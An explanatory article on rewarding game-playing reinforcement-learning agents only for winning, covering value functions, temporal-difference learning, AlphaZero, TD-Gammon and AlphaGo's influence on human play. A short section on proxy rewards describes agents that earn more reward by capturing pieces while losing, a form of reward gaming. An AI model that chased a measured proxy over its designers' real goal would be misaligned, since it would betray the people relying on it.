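# Rewarding game-playing agents only for winning

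## What does it mean to reward an agent only for winning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the right actions. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and over many attempts changes its behaviour to collect more. Researchers have trained programs this way to play backgammon, chess, Go and many video games, and each time they had to decide what to reward. An outcome reward depends only on the result, and is typically +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A proxy reward is given for things that usually go with winning, such as captured pieces or points. A shaped reward adds intermediate rewards to an outcome reward, in the hope of faster learning.

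### One game of chess

The agent is the learning program. Its environment is everything it cannot change at will, which in chess means the board, the rules and the opponent. The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), also places the calculation of the reward in the environment, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to alter it.

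Suppose the agent plays White in a game of chess. It receives the current position and picks a legal move, and the opponent replies. The agent then receives the new position and a reward. The reward is 0 after the first move, and it is still 0 when the agent wins a knight on move 14 and when it loses a rook on move 22. On move 40 the agent gives checkmate and receives a reward of +1.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing a move in each position. It can be a simple table or a long calculation, and it can involve chance, for example by choosing a knight move seven times in ten and a bishop move otherwise. Training changes the policy to increase the agent's return, which is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the game. In the game above, the return from the first move is 1, the sum of thirty-nine rewards of 0 and one reward of 1.

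Many learning methods shrink rewards that arrive later. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here G is the return and R₁, R₂ and so on are the successive rewards. With γ = 0.99, a checkmate on move 40 is worth 0.99³⁹, or about 0.68, at the start of the game, and a checkmate on move 20 is worth about 0.83. Discounting therefore adds a mild preference for quick wins and slow defeats. With γ = 1, a win counts the same whenever it comes.

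The value function is the agent's learned estimate of the return it can expect from a position. It approximates v(s) = E[G | s], the average return over all the games that could follow from position s if the agent keeps to its policy. Under an outcome reward without discounting, v(s) is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. A position from which the agent wins 50% of its games, draws 30% and loses 20% has a value of 0.3.

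Sutton and Barto illustrate the idea with noughts and crosses. The player keeps a table of every possible board, with a current estimate of the chance of winning from each. Boards with three of the player's own marks in a row get 1. Lost and drawn boards get 0, because this example treats a draw as a loss. Every other board starts with a guess of 0.5. The player usually moves to the available board with the highest number, but occasionally tries another move at random to see what happens. Chess has too many positions for a table, so a chess program uses a neural network to estimate the value of new positions.

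### What the designer has to know

For most of the history of computer chess, programmers wrote their own knowledge of good play into their programs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes this approach in Stockfish, which won the 2016 computer championship. Stockfish measured many features of each position, including material, with separate point values for the middlegame and the endgame, the squares on which each piece stands well, trapped pieces, pawn structure and king safety. Each feature had a weight, which the programmers set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, and the program used the weighted sum to evaluate the position. The sum was reliable only in quiet positions, so a special search first played out any pending captures and checks. The program used other rules to decide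 which lines of play to skip. It took its first moves from an opening book and used a database for perfect play in endings with six or sometimes seven pieces. Experts developed these methods over several decades.

When an agent is rewarded for signs of good play, it finds the moves itself, and the designer only has to list the signs and choose a reward for each. Choosing the rewards is difficult. To reward a captured knight correctly, a designer would have to know how much a knight contributes to winning in every position the agent might reach, including strange ones that no human player would enter. An error is also more serious than in a handwritten program. If Stockfish's weight for a knight was too high, the program misjudged some positions but still aimed for checkmate, whereas an agent that gets too high a reward for knights is trained partly to collect them.

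To use an outcome reward, the designer needs a way to recognise a win. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind used this kind of reward to train a program called AlphaZero through self-play, meaning games against itself. They list all the knowledge of the game that they put in. AlphaZero had the rules, which it used to work out where moves would lead and to score finished games. Its network received the board as a grid. The designers used the typical number of legal moves to set how much the program experimented, and they stopped very long games, which counted as draws in chess. The list includes nothing about the value of a queen or the importance of the centre.

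That saving in knowledge required more computation. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, which the team generated on 5,000 specialised processors. The trained program then played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none. The match is good evidence that a program can learn strong chess from results alone, but it does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the two programs also searched and judged positions in quite different ways.

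Chess suits this approach unusually well because its rules clearly define who has won. Sutton and Barto point out that some goals are much harder to turn into a reward, such as having a household robot perform a complex set of tasks skilfully.

### What to achieve, not how

Sutton and Barto conclude from cases like these that a designer should use the reward to tell the agent "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". In their chess example, the designer should reward the agent only for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board. They argue that an agent rewarded for such subgoals might find a way to reach them without reaching the real goal, for instance by learning to take the opponent's pieces even when that loses the game.

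Suppose a designer keeps the outcome reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and adds 0.25 for every captured piece or pawn. An agent that gives checkmate after four captures earns 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that captures thirteen times and then walks into checkmate earns −1 + 3.25 = 2.25. The second agent lost but earned more reward, and reward is all that guides its training. A smaller bonus would prevent this particular reversal, but the designer would have to work out how small, and that depends on how the agent ends up playing. Agents have gone wrong in this way in practice too.

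Sutton and Barto qualify the rule in a later chapter of their textbook. They note that because an agent has limited time, computing power and information, one with a somewhat different goal can sometimes end up closer to what its designer wanted. They compare this with taste. Animals cannot measure the nutritional content of most foods, so they evolved a liking for certain flavours, which usually works tolerably well.

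They also report that Reddy and colleagues (2016) trained a simulated glider to climb on rising air. At first, they rewarded it at the end of each flight for the height it had gained, with a large penalty for touching the ground, and it failed to learn over flights of realistic length. It learned best when they rewarded it at every step according to the speed and acceleration of the upward wind. So the rule protects against an agent learning the wrong thing, but doesn't ensure that it learns at all.

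### Reward and value

An agent rewarded only for winning at chess can still learn to take material into account, as it must to play well. Reward defines the agent's goal, and value is its estimate of how well placed it is to reach that goal. The agent chooses its moves by value, so it can have a reason to take a queen even though the capture earns no reward. Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, since values are only predictions of reward. Most of the work in learning is estimating values, because the agent has to do this from experience, while the environment provides rewards directly.

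Sutton used chess to explain this in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The long-term goal is to win, but a player also wants to learn from shorter-term events such as taking a piece. Taking one raises the player's prediction of winning, and that rise immediately reinforces the move that caused it. For example, an agent might judge its position at 0.1 before capturing a queen and at 0.8 afterwards. The reward for the capture is 0, but the agent still learns to favour the move because its estimate has risen by 0.7.

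The value an agent learns to place on a capture differs from a reward for captures because the results of games can correct it. If the queen was bait and the agent is soon checkmated, training lowers its estimate for similar positions, making it less likely to capture the queen in them. A fixed bonus of 0.25 for the capture would stay at 0.25 however many games the agent lost because of it. An agent rewarded only for the outcome can therefore learn to value a queen in nearly every position and still give one away when that wins.

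The same distinction settles where a designer should put knowledge about good play. In a footnote to their rule, Sutton and Barto recommend the initial policy or the initial value function. They later give a formula for the second:

v̂(s) = w·x(s) + v₀(s)

The term v₀(s) is the designer's first guess at the value of position s. In chess it could be a simple count of material. The agent learns the other term, in which x(s) is a list of measured features of the position and w is a list of adjustable weights. If all the weights start at zero, the agent's first estimates are exactly the designer's, and training then moves them towards what the results support. A poor guess may slow learning, and Sutton and Barto warn that even a sensible one does not always speed it up, but the guess does not change the agent's goal. Most intermediate rewards come with no such guarantee, though potential-based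 shaping does by construction.

### Can a reward express any goal?

Rewarding an agent only for winning rests on an assumption that Sutton named the reward hypothesis: everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward.

Researchers dispute the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that it holds for exactly those goals that satisfy five conditions on how someone with the goal would rank possible outcomes. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that some real aims break these conditions. One condition requires that any two outcomes can be ranked, but people may hold values, such as happiness and justice, that they cannot rank against each other. Another rules out aims that are sensitive to risk. *Illuminating the Three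 Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) raises a similar objection from biology, where an animal has to gather food while keeping danger below some limit. A similar goal in chess would be to win as often as possible while losing no more than one game in twenty.

Rewarding only winning is simple by comparison, but the choice of rewards still determines how the agent weighs a draw against the risk of losing. If a win is worth +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a certain draw is worth exactly as much as an even chance of winning or losing. A player who must win the last round of a tournament would prefer the even chance, so a designer who wanted an agent to play that way would have to move the reward for a draw closer to −1.

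### Sparse rewards and outcome rewards

Writers often call an outcome reward a sparse reward, and in chess it is one, since it is zero at every move but the last. But "sparse" only describes how often a reward arrives, while a "dense" reward gives feedback at most steps. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines a reward as sparse if a very small but nonzero fraction of all possible steps from one situation to the next earn more than the usual base reward, which is typically zero. The definition does not depend on what the rewarded steps are, so a racing game that rewards a car at each of a few widely spaced checkpoints has a sparse reward, even though a car can collect it at every checkpoint and finish last.

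A football simulation in *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) offers two rewards, neither of which rewards winning itself. One gives +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. The other adds 0.1 the first time the agent reaches each of ten zones on the way to the opponent's goal. The simulation's designers included it because goals are so rare that a beginner may get no signal from them. The zone reward is plainly a proxy for winning. The goal reward looks closer to winning, but over a match it adds up to the goal difference. A team that wins every match 1–0 averages 1 per match, while a team that alternates between winning 6–0 and losing 0–1 averages 2.5 despite losing half its matches.

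A reward given only for winning can also be dense. In a single round of rock, paper, scissors, each player moves only once, so the reward for the result arrives at every step.

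## How can one result at the end of a game teach good moves?

An agent rewarded only for the outcome receives a single +1 after a forty-move win. Some of those moves helped, many made little difference, and one may have been a blunder that the opponent missed. Working out which moves caused the result is called the credit assignment problem. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky described it in 1961, and Sutton and Barto regard every method in their textbook as, in a sense, an attempt to solve it.

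In the early 1960s Donald Michie described MENACE, a machine that learned noughts and crosses using one matchbox for each possible position. Each box held beads whose colours stood for the available moves, and the operator chose MENACE's move by drawing a bead at random. After the game, the operator added or removed beads in the boxes used, depending on the result. A win therefore rewarded bad moves along with good ones. The scheme can still work because a bad move turns up in fewer wins than a good one, so it gains fewer beads over many games.

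### Averaging the results

Monte Carlo learning applies the same idea to the value function. The agent waits until the game is over, then moves its estimate for every position it passed through towards the return that followed:

V(S) ← V(S) + α[G − V(S)]

Here V(S) is the current estimate for position S, G is the return, and the arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old estimate. The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. If the estimate is 0.3, α is 0.1 and the agent loses, so that G is −1, the new estimate is 0.3 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.3) = 0.17. After many games the estimate is close to the average result from that position, with recent games counting for more.

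Averaging is noisy because the result of a game also depends on every other move in it. Suppose one move wins 52% of games and another wins 50%, with no draws. The agent would need about 5,000 games with each move for that gap to be twice the typical sampling error.

### Learning from the next position

Temporal-difference learning doesn't wait for the result. It moves the value of each position towards the value of the next one:

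V(S) ← V(S) + α[R + γV(S′) − V(S)]

S′ is the next position, R is the reward received on the way to it, and γ is the discount factor. When only the outcome is rewarded, R is zero until the last move, so each earlier estimate moves part of the way towards the one that follows it. A finished game has a value of 0 because no rewards remain, so the estimate for the position before the last move moves towards R, which is the game's result.

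Suppose a game always passes through positions A, B and C and then ends in a win, which gives a reward of +1. All the values start at 0, the step size is 0.5 and there is no discount. The agent updates each position's value as it leaves that position.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After game 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After game 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After game 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

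In the first game only C changes, because the positions after A and B still have a value of 0. In the second game B moves halfway towards C's new value of 0.5, reaching 0.25, and C rises to 0.75. In the third game A changes for the first time, to 0 + 0.5 × (0.25 − 0) = 0.125, while B rises to 0.25 + 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.5 and C to 0.75 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.875. The result affects one earlier position with each game, and with more games all three values approach 1.

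Monte Carlo learning would be faster here, giving all three positions a value of 0.5 after one game and 0.875 after three. But this game never branches and always ends in a win, so there is no noise for temporal-difference learning to reduce.

Sutton and Barto show the difference between Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning with eight short sequences of experience. Position B occurs in all eight, and is followed by a reward of 1 six times and 0 twice. Position A occurs once, in a sequence that leads to B and ends with 0. Monte Carlo learning gives A a value of 0, because the only return after A was 0. Temporal-difference learning, if it goes over the same data until the estimates settle, gives A a value of 0.75, because A led to B and B is worth 0.75. If what happens after B doesn't depend on how the agent got there, 0.75 is the better prediction. Similarly, a chess player who reaches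 a winning endgame by a new route and then spoils it can reason that the route may still be good.

Sutton and Barto also compared the methods on a random walk. The walker starts in the middle of a row of five positions and steps left or right with equal probability until it leaves the row. It gets a reward of 1 for leaving on the right and 0 for leaving on the left, so the true values run from 1/6 to 5/6. They started all the estimates at 0.5 and averaged the errors over 100 runs. Temporal-difference learning was consistently more accurate. They add that this is usually true in practice on tasks involving chance, although as of 2018 nobody had proved that either method was faster in general.

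Once the estimates are reasonably good, temporal-difference learning can also locate a mistake. Suppose the agent's estimates during a lost game are 0.1, 0.2, −0.6 and −0.5, and the final result is −1. For the first position, the Monte Carlo error is −1 − 0.1 = −1.1. The temporal-difference errors are +0.1, −0.8, +0.1 and −0.5, the changes from each estimate to the next and from the last estimate to the result. They also add up to −1.1, but the largest is the drop from 0.2 to −0.6, which is probably where the agent blundered.

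Many methods lie between these two. Some use eligibility traces, which pass each temporal-difference error back to several earlier positions at once, so the result doesn't have to travel back one position at a time. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, learned by temporal differences. AlphaZero trains its value estimates on final results, as in Monte Carlo learning, and also uses search.

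### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero uses a single neural network that takes a position s and outputs a list of move probabilities **p**, which serves as a first suggestion of what to play, and a number v between −1 and 1, which estimates the game's result. The network's weights θ start at random values, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move in training, AlphaZero runs a search of 800 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a line of play, favouring moves that earlier simulations have rarely tried, that the network gives a high probability, or that have led to high values so far. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search includes that estimate in the average for each move that led there. If the simulation reaches the end of a game, the search uses the actual result instead.

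AlphaZero then counts how often the search tried each move. If 640 of the 800 simulations began with the same knight move, that move gets a share of 0.8. AlphaZero chooses its move at random, using these shares, written **π**, as the probabilities. It also adds some noise to the network's suggestions before searching, so that its games don't all follow the same path.

When the game ends, AlphaZero scores it as z = +1, 0 or −1. It then trains on positions from its games, each stored with the search's shares **π** and the final result z. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

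l = (z − v)² − **π**·log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² trains the value estimate, v. If the network gave a position v = 0.2 and the player to move went on to lose, so that z = −1, the term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The result of one game is weak evidence of how good a position is. But over many games, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is the average result, so training pushes v towards that average.

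The term −**π**·log **p** trains the move suggestions to match the search. Suppose a position has three legal moves. The network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search gives them shares of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The term is then about 1.19. It would fall to its minimum, about 0.64, if the network's probabilities equaled the search's shares. The last term discourages large weights, and the constant c sets how strongly.

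AlphaZero then plays more games with the updated network and trains on those. Silver and colleagues ran 700,000 training steps, each using 4,096 positions. In chess the program overtook Stockfish after about 300,000 steps, or four hours. Their later journal article, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), reports that separate training runs reached similar strength, so the success didn't depend on a lucky start.

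The loop improves the network because the search looks further ahead than the network does alone. Suppose the untrained network is given a position with checkmate in one move. One of the 800 simulations will probably try that move and get a result of +1, and the search will then return to it repeatedly. The network is then trained to suggest that move and to give similar positions a high value. Later searches can use that value without playing on to checkmate, and so can find the moves that lead to such positions. Knowledge of good play spreads back from the end of the game, much as it did through A, B and C.

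### Piece values from results alone

None of this tells AlphaZero what a queen is worth. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, worked out piece values from its games. They trained AlphaZero on ordinary chess and, separately, on nine variants with slightly different rules. For each set of rules, they had the trained program play 10,000 games against itself at one second per move. They then fitted a simple formula that predicts the result of a game from the material on the board:

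g(s) = tanh(w·d)

Here d lists a constant and how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens one player has than the other, and w is a list of weights. The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. Tomašev and colleagues chose the weights that best predicted the results, then divided them all by the pawn's weight.

| | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
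| Usual values for human players | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| AlphaZero, ordinary chess | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| AlphaZero, pawns can always advance two squares | 1 | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| AlphaZero, pawns can also move sideways | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The piece values for ordinary chess are close to those in chess books, even though AlphaZero was rewarded only for results. In the variant where pawns can move sideways, pawns are much stronger, and a knight is worth fewer than two of them. Rewards for captures based on the usual values would have made knights count for too much in that variant, whereas the reward for results needed no change.

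These numbers describe AlphaZero's games but don't show that its network contains a list of piece values. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against treating them as a gold standard, since a piece's value depends on the position and AlphaZero's games don't cover the full variety of human play. Beal and Smith had already obtained piece values for chess and shogi (Japanese chess) more directly. Their program started with random piece values and improved them by temporal-difference learning from self-play, according to Silver and colleagues.

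### When AlphaZero learned what

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied the network's internal workings. They trained AlphaZero for a million steps and saved copies along the way. Using positions from 100,000 human games, they calculated scores for concepts that chess players use, such as king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). Most of the broader concepts came from Stockfish's handwritten evaluation, and the researchers wrote another 116 themselves.

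The researchers used a test called a probe to see whether a weighted sum of the activity in each layer of each saved copy of the network could predict a concept's score. They measured the probe's accuracy on new positions by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always gives the average. For Stockfish's overall score, r² was very low early in training, began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, passed 0.75 by 64,000 and levelled off at about 128,000. A second training run gave similar results.

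A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses a concept when it judges a position, so McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's value estimates from the concepts. Material began to matter at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. When they used only differences in the number of pieces, the weights approached the usual piece values after 128,000 steps.

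The network's opening moves changed during the same period. An untrained network gives all twenty legal replies to White's king's-pawn opening equal probability, so the four most familiar replies have a combined probability of 20%. That figure began to climb quickly after 25,000 steps and reached 80% by about 60,000. AlphaZero learned the rough value of the pieces first, and standard openings soon afterwards.

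Before seeing these measurements, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, compared games the saved copies had played against each other. He found that the copy from 16,000 steps misjudged material in complicated positions and lost pieces in bad exchanges. The copy from 32,000 steps judged material well but underestimated attacks on its king, and the copy from 64,000 steps handled those attacks better. His account matches the order in which the concepts began to predict the network's value estimates.

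McGrath and colleagues point out that a probe may detect something that accompanies a concept rather than the concept itself, and that their method shows correlation, not cause. Several concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard to detect at any stage. The probes could also find only ideas that people had already written down, and *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in AlphaZero's games that don't appear in human games. Still, the main finding doesn't depend on any one concept. A network trained on results and its own searches learned to evaluate unfinished games partly by the signs that human players use.

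### When the signal never arrives

All these methods work only if some results differ. If an agent gets 1 for solving a puzzle and 0 otherwise, and it has never solved one, every return is 0 and every estimate stays at 0. No move looks better than another, so the agent has to solve a puzzle by luck before it can learn anything.

If random play wins with probability p, the first win takes 1/p games on average. Suppose a puzzle requires twenty correct choices in a row, each between two options. Random play solves it with probability (1/2)²⁰, so the first success takes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 attempts on average. Even after that many attempts, there is about a 37% chance that the agent has not succeeded once. Ten more choices would raise the average to over a billion attempts.

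Self-play usually avoids this problem in two-player games. A beginner playing against a copy of itself faces an opponent who blunders just as often, and whenever a game has a winner, one side receives +1 and the other −1. Go suits this especially well because every game has a winner under the rules AlphaZero used. In chess, some random games last so long that they count as draws, but enough end in checkmate for learning to start. McGrath and colleagues began training with a million positions from completely random games.

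A beginner would lose every game against a much stronger opponent, and it would learn as little from a reward that is always −1 as from one that is always 0. Wins can become scarce even when the gap in strength isn't large. When McGrath and colleagues matched a copy of AlphaZero from 32,000 training steps against one from 64,000, starting from sharp, tactical openings, the 32,000-step copy won only 4.1% of the games. In self-play the opponent improves at the same rate as the agent, so the games stay close. Training against a strong opponent can work if the agent has a head start. Silver and colleagues mention KnightCap, an earlier chess program that reached human master level this way, with initial piece values that its designer had set by hand.

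Self-play can produce too few decisive results later on, when both sides play well. Tomašev and colleagues found that AlphaZero drew more of its games against itself when it had more time per move, both in ordinary chess and in all nine variants they tested. If every game were a draw, the agent would again learn nothing from the results.

A single-player game has no opponent as weak as the beginner. A maze with twenty forks doesn't get easier to suit a beginner, who may wander for a very long time without reaching the exit. Minsky called this the plateau problem.

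More frequent success wouldn't always be enough for an agent to learn. The simulated glider got feedback at the end of every flight and still failed to learn. Each flight lasted two and a half minutes, with a decision every second, so the glider had only one number by which to judge 150 decisions made in turbulent air. Sutton and Barto report that eligibility traces didn't help.

When success is too rare, a designer can start the agent close to the goal. In the puzzle with twenty choices, the agent could begin with only the last five left, and would then succeed once in 32 attempts on average. After it has learned those five, it starts with ten left. It already knows how to finish, so it needs luck only for the five new choices, again about 32 attempts. The four stages take about 128 attempts in total if one success is enough to learn each stage. If the agent must succeed a hundred times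 by random play in each stage, the total is about 12,800, still far below a million.

Sutton and Barto recommend this kind of graded training, which the psychologist B. F. Skinner used with animals. It helps the agent succeed more often while still rewarding only success. However, the designer has to be able to start the game near its end, and the stages have to connect. In chess, the designer can easily set up a board on which White can force checkmate in two moves. But an agent that practises only endings in which it is already a queen ahead will not learn how to win the queen.

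## Does rewarding only the result lead agents to new strategies?

Experts are sometimes wrong about their own game. Tesauro (1995) reports in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that backgammon and Othello experts had given up many nearly universal beliefs over the previous twenty years. A designer who rewards a method of play must base it on current beliefs, and any mistake in those beliefs becomes part of the agent's goal. If the designer rewards only the result, the agent is free to use a method that experts have rejected or never considered.

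Suppose a chess agent gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus 0.1 for every point of material it captures and −0.1 for every point it loses. A queen counts as nine points, so giving one up for nothing reduces the agent's reward by 0.9. If there are no draws, each extra percentage point in the chance of winning adds 0.02 to the expected reward. The agent will therefore sacrifice its queen only if doing so raises its chance of winning by more than 45 percentage points, whereas an agent rewarded only for the result would do so for any increase.

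An agent trained with the material bonus could still surprise its designer, for example by finding clever ways to win pieces. But the bonus would discourage strategies that sacrifice a lot of material to win slightly more often. Rewarding only the result removes that obstacle, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will find anything new. Where experts already play the best moves, a successful agent will play them too.

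### TD-Gammon and the backgammon openings

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers in opposite directions along a track. A player can hit an opponent's checker that stands alone and send it back to the start. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed in the early 1990s, estimated the value of every position it could reach with its roll and chose the highest-valued one.

The backgammon agent received a reward only at the end of each game. The reward distinguished a normal win from a gammon, which counts double under the rules of backgammon because the loser has not yet removed any checkers from the board. It was therefore still an outcome reward, though it measured the result in points.

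Tesauro gave the first version no knowledge of good play. Its input was little more than the number of checkers at each location, and its network started with random weights. Early games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human play. Within a few thousand games, the program had learned to hit exposed checkers and protect its own. After 200,000 games, it played about as well as Neurogammon, his earlier program that had won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. Neurogammon had learned from recorded expert games, and its inputs included measurements that experts consider important.

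Tesauro then added Neurogammon's expert inputs to TD-Gammon and continued to train it on the results of self-play. This version was much stronger than any earlier backgammon program. Sutton and Barto list the results of the matches that it and its successors played against some of the world's best players.

| Version | Training games | Looks ahead to | Result against experts | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
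| 1.0 | 300,000 | its own move | −13 points in 51 games | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | the opponent's reply | −7 points in 38 games | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | the opponent's reply | −1 point in 40 games | −0.03 |
| 3.0 | 1,500,000 | one move further | +6 points in 20 games | +0.30 |

These are small samples for a game with dice, but expert analysis also provided evidence of the program's strength. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, studied dozens of its games and considered its positional judgement far better than his own. He found it weaker in technical positions that a human could calculate.

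TD-Gammon also changed how experts open the game. For thirty years, nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which means moving one checker to a valuable point where the opponent might hit it. TD-Gammon rated splitting the two checkers furthest from home as the better play. In 1992 the former world champion Bill Robertie published an analysis in which TD-Gammon played out both choices many times with different dice, and splitting did better. A few leading players tried it and had some notable tournament successes. Tesauro reports that by 1995 splitting had almost entirely replaced slotting in tournaments.

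A program's own analysis is weak evidence that its preferred move is right, because the program could make the same mistakes when playing the positions out. The tournament results are more independent evidence. Tesauro's other main example relies more on the program's analysis. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the world's highest-rated player, rolled a double four and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon chose a different play, which was better by nearly a tenth of a point according to its own analysis.

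The versions that experts studied all had the expert inputs, so TD-Gammon had human help in finding these plays. But the inputs only described the position. The program learned from results how much weight to give them, and its evaluations could differ from those of the experts who devised the inputs.

### Go with and without human games

In Go, players place stones on a grid and try to surround more of the board than their opponent. Handwritten rules had never judged unfinished games well. Sutton and Barto quote Martin Müller's 2002 prediction that "no simple yet reasonable evaluation function will ever be found for Go". *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, explains that programs had to use human games or self-play to learn how to judge unfinished games.

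DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from both expert games and self-play. DeepMind first trained a network to predict expert moves, using a database of nearly 30 million. It then trained a copy of that network by self-play, with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. AlphaGo Zero, its successor, started from random weights and used no human games.

| Program | Used human games? | Opponent | Score |
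|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Yes | Fan Hui, European champion | 5–0 |
| AlphaGo | Yes | Lee Sedol, 18-time world champion | 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Leading professionals, online | 60–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days | No | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network, after 40 days | No | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |

The best-known new move in Go, AlphaGo's 37th in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, came from a program whose training started with human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) write in *AlphaZero* that AlphaGo's inventive moves in the match, including this one, overturned hundreds of years of thinking. Lee had thought the program merely calculated probabilities, but the move persuaded him that it was creative.

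AlphaGo's design helps explain how it could depart from human play. During a game, the network that predicted expert moves suggested which moves to examine. A separate value network, trained on the results of self-play, estimated who would win from the positions those moves led to. AlphaGo averaged this estimate with the results of quick simulated games. Human play therefore guided which moves AlphaGo examined, but its estimates of who would win came largely from game results.

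When the DeepMind team also tried taking suggestions from the network trained to win, AlphaGo played worse against people. The researchers suspected that this network had adapted too closely to the best moves and was less prepared for the wider range that humans play.

AlphaGo Zero is a closer test of what human examples contribute. Its designers trained a second network with the same structure to predict human moves, using nearly 30 million positions from 160,000 games. At first, this network played better than AlphaGo Zero. After a day of training, AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player, although the second network still predicted expert moves better. AlphaGo Zero must therefore have learned something that imitation did not teach. It also discovered new variations of classical sequences of moves and came to prefer them.

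### AlphaZero and the value of material

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied heavily on human knowledge. Grandmasters helped design the features it used to judge positions, and its programmers tuned the weights. Silver and colleagues describe its design as very similar to Stockfish's. Its fast search could still find moves its designers had not expected. But when the search could not reach a clear result, the program depended on what its designers had thought to measure.

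AlphaZero had no such list of features. In its first match with Stockfish, in 2017, it won 28 games and drew 72. In a later match of 1,000 games, with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, it won 155, drew 839 and lost 6. It also won matches against a newer development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. In shogi it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, and in Go it won 61% against AlphaGo Zero.

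The grandmaster Matthew Sadler and the Women's International Master Natasha Regan analysed thousands of AlphaZero's chess games. The program seemed to put less weight on material than people do, and often gave up pieces early for advantages that took many moves to appear. A fixed reward for material would have discouraged such sacrifices. AlphaZero also kept its own pieces active and restricted its opponent's. In shogi, the champion Yoshiharu Habu noted that it moved its king to the centre of the board, against established theory, and still kept control of the game.

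The sacrifices do not contradict the piece values that Tomašev and colleagues worked out from AlphaZero's games, even though those values were close to the usual ones. The values only compare the pieces with one another, so a player can think a queen is worth nine or ten pawns and still care less than most people about being a few pawns behind.

AlphaZero's chess also resembled human play in some ways. The former world champion Garry Kasparov was pleased that its style was dynamic, like his own. During training, the program rediscovered and frequently played each of the twelve most popular human openings. McGrath and colleagues compared its training with the history of human chess and found that it initially tried different openings from those people had used, and a wider variety of them. With a reward based only on the outcome, AlphaZero reached both familiar and unfamiliar strategies, and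 it kept many of the familiar ones.

### What people learned from the new play

If the programs' new strategies are good, people should be able to improve by studying them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, using more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They considered only the first 60 moves of each game.

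The researchers judged each move with KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. They compared the estimated chance of winning after the player's move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move, and subtracted the difference from 100. If KataGo's move would win 52% of the time and the player's 49%, the player's move scored 97. They also measured how early each game departed from every previous game in the data.

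The quality of professional Go play changed comparatively little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and strong Go programs became available. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game, although the growing number of past games should have made the first new move come later.

New moves improved the most after the strong programs appeared. Before then, the move that first made a game differ from past games scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. New moves then improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60. This left a gap of only 0.09 points, so new moves were almost as good as other moves.

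Players may have improved partly by memorising the programs' moves, but memorisation can't easily explain all of the improvement. Shin and colleagues found that about 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, and the rest still showed the improvement after they removed those moves. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, although 99% of games had become new by move 21, which makes memorisation impractical. Replies improved even when the opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line.

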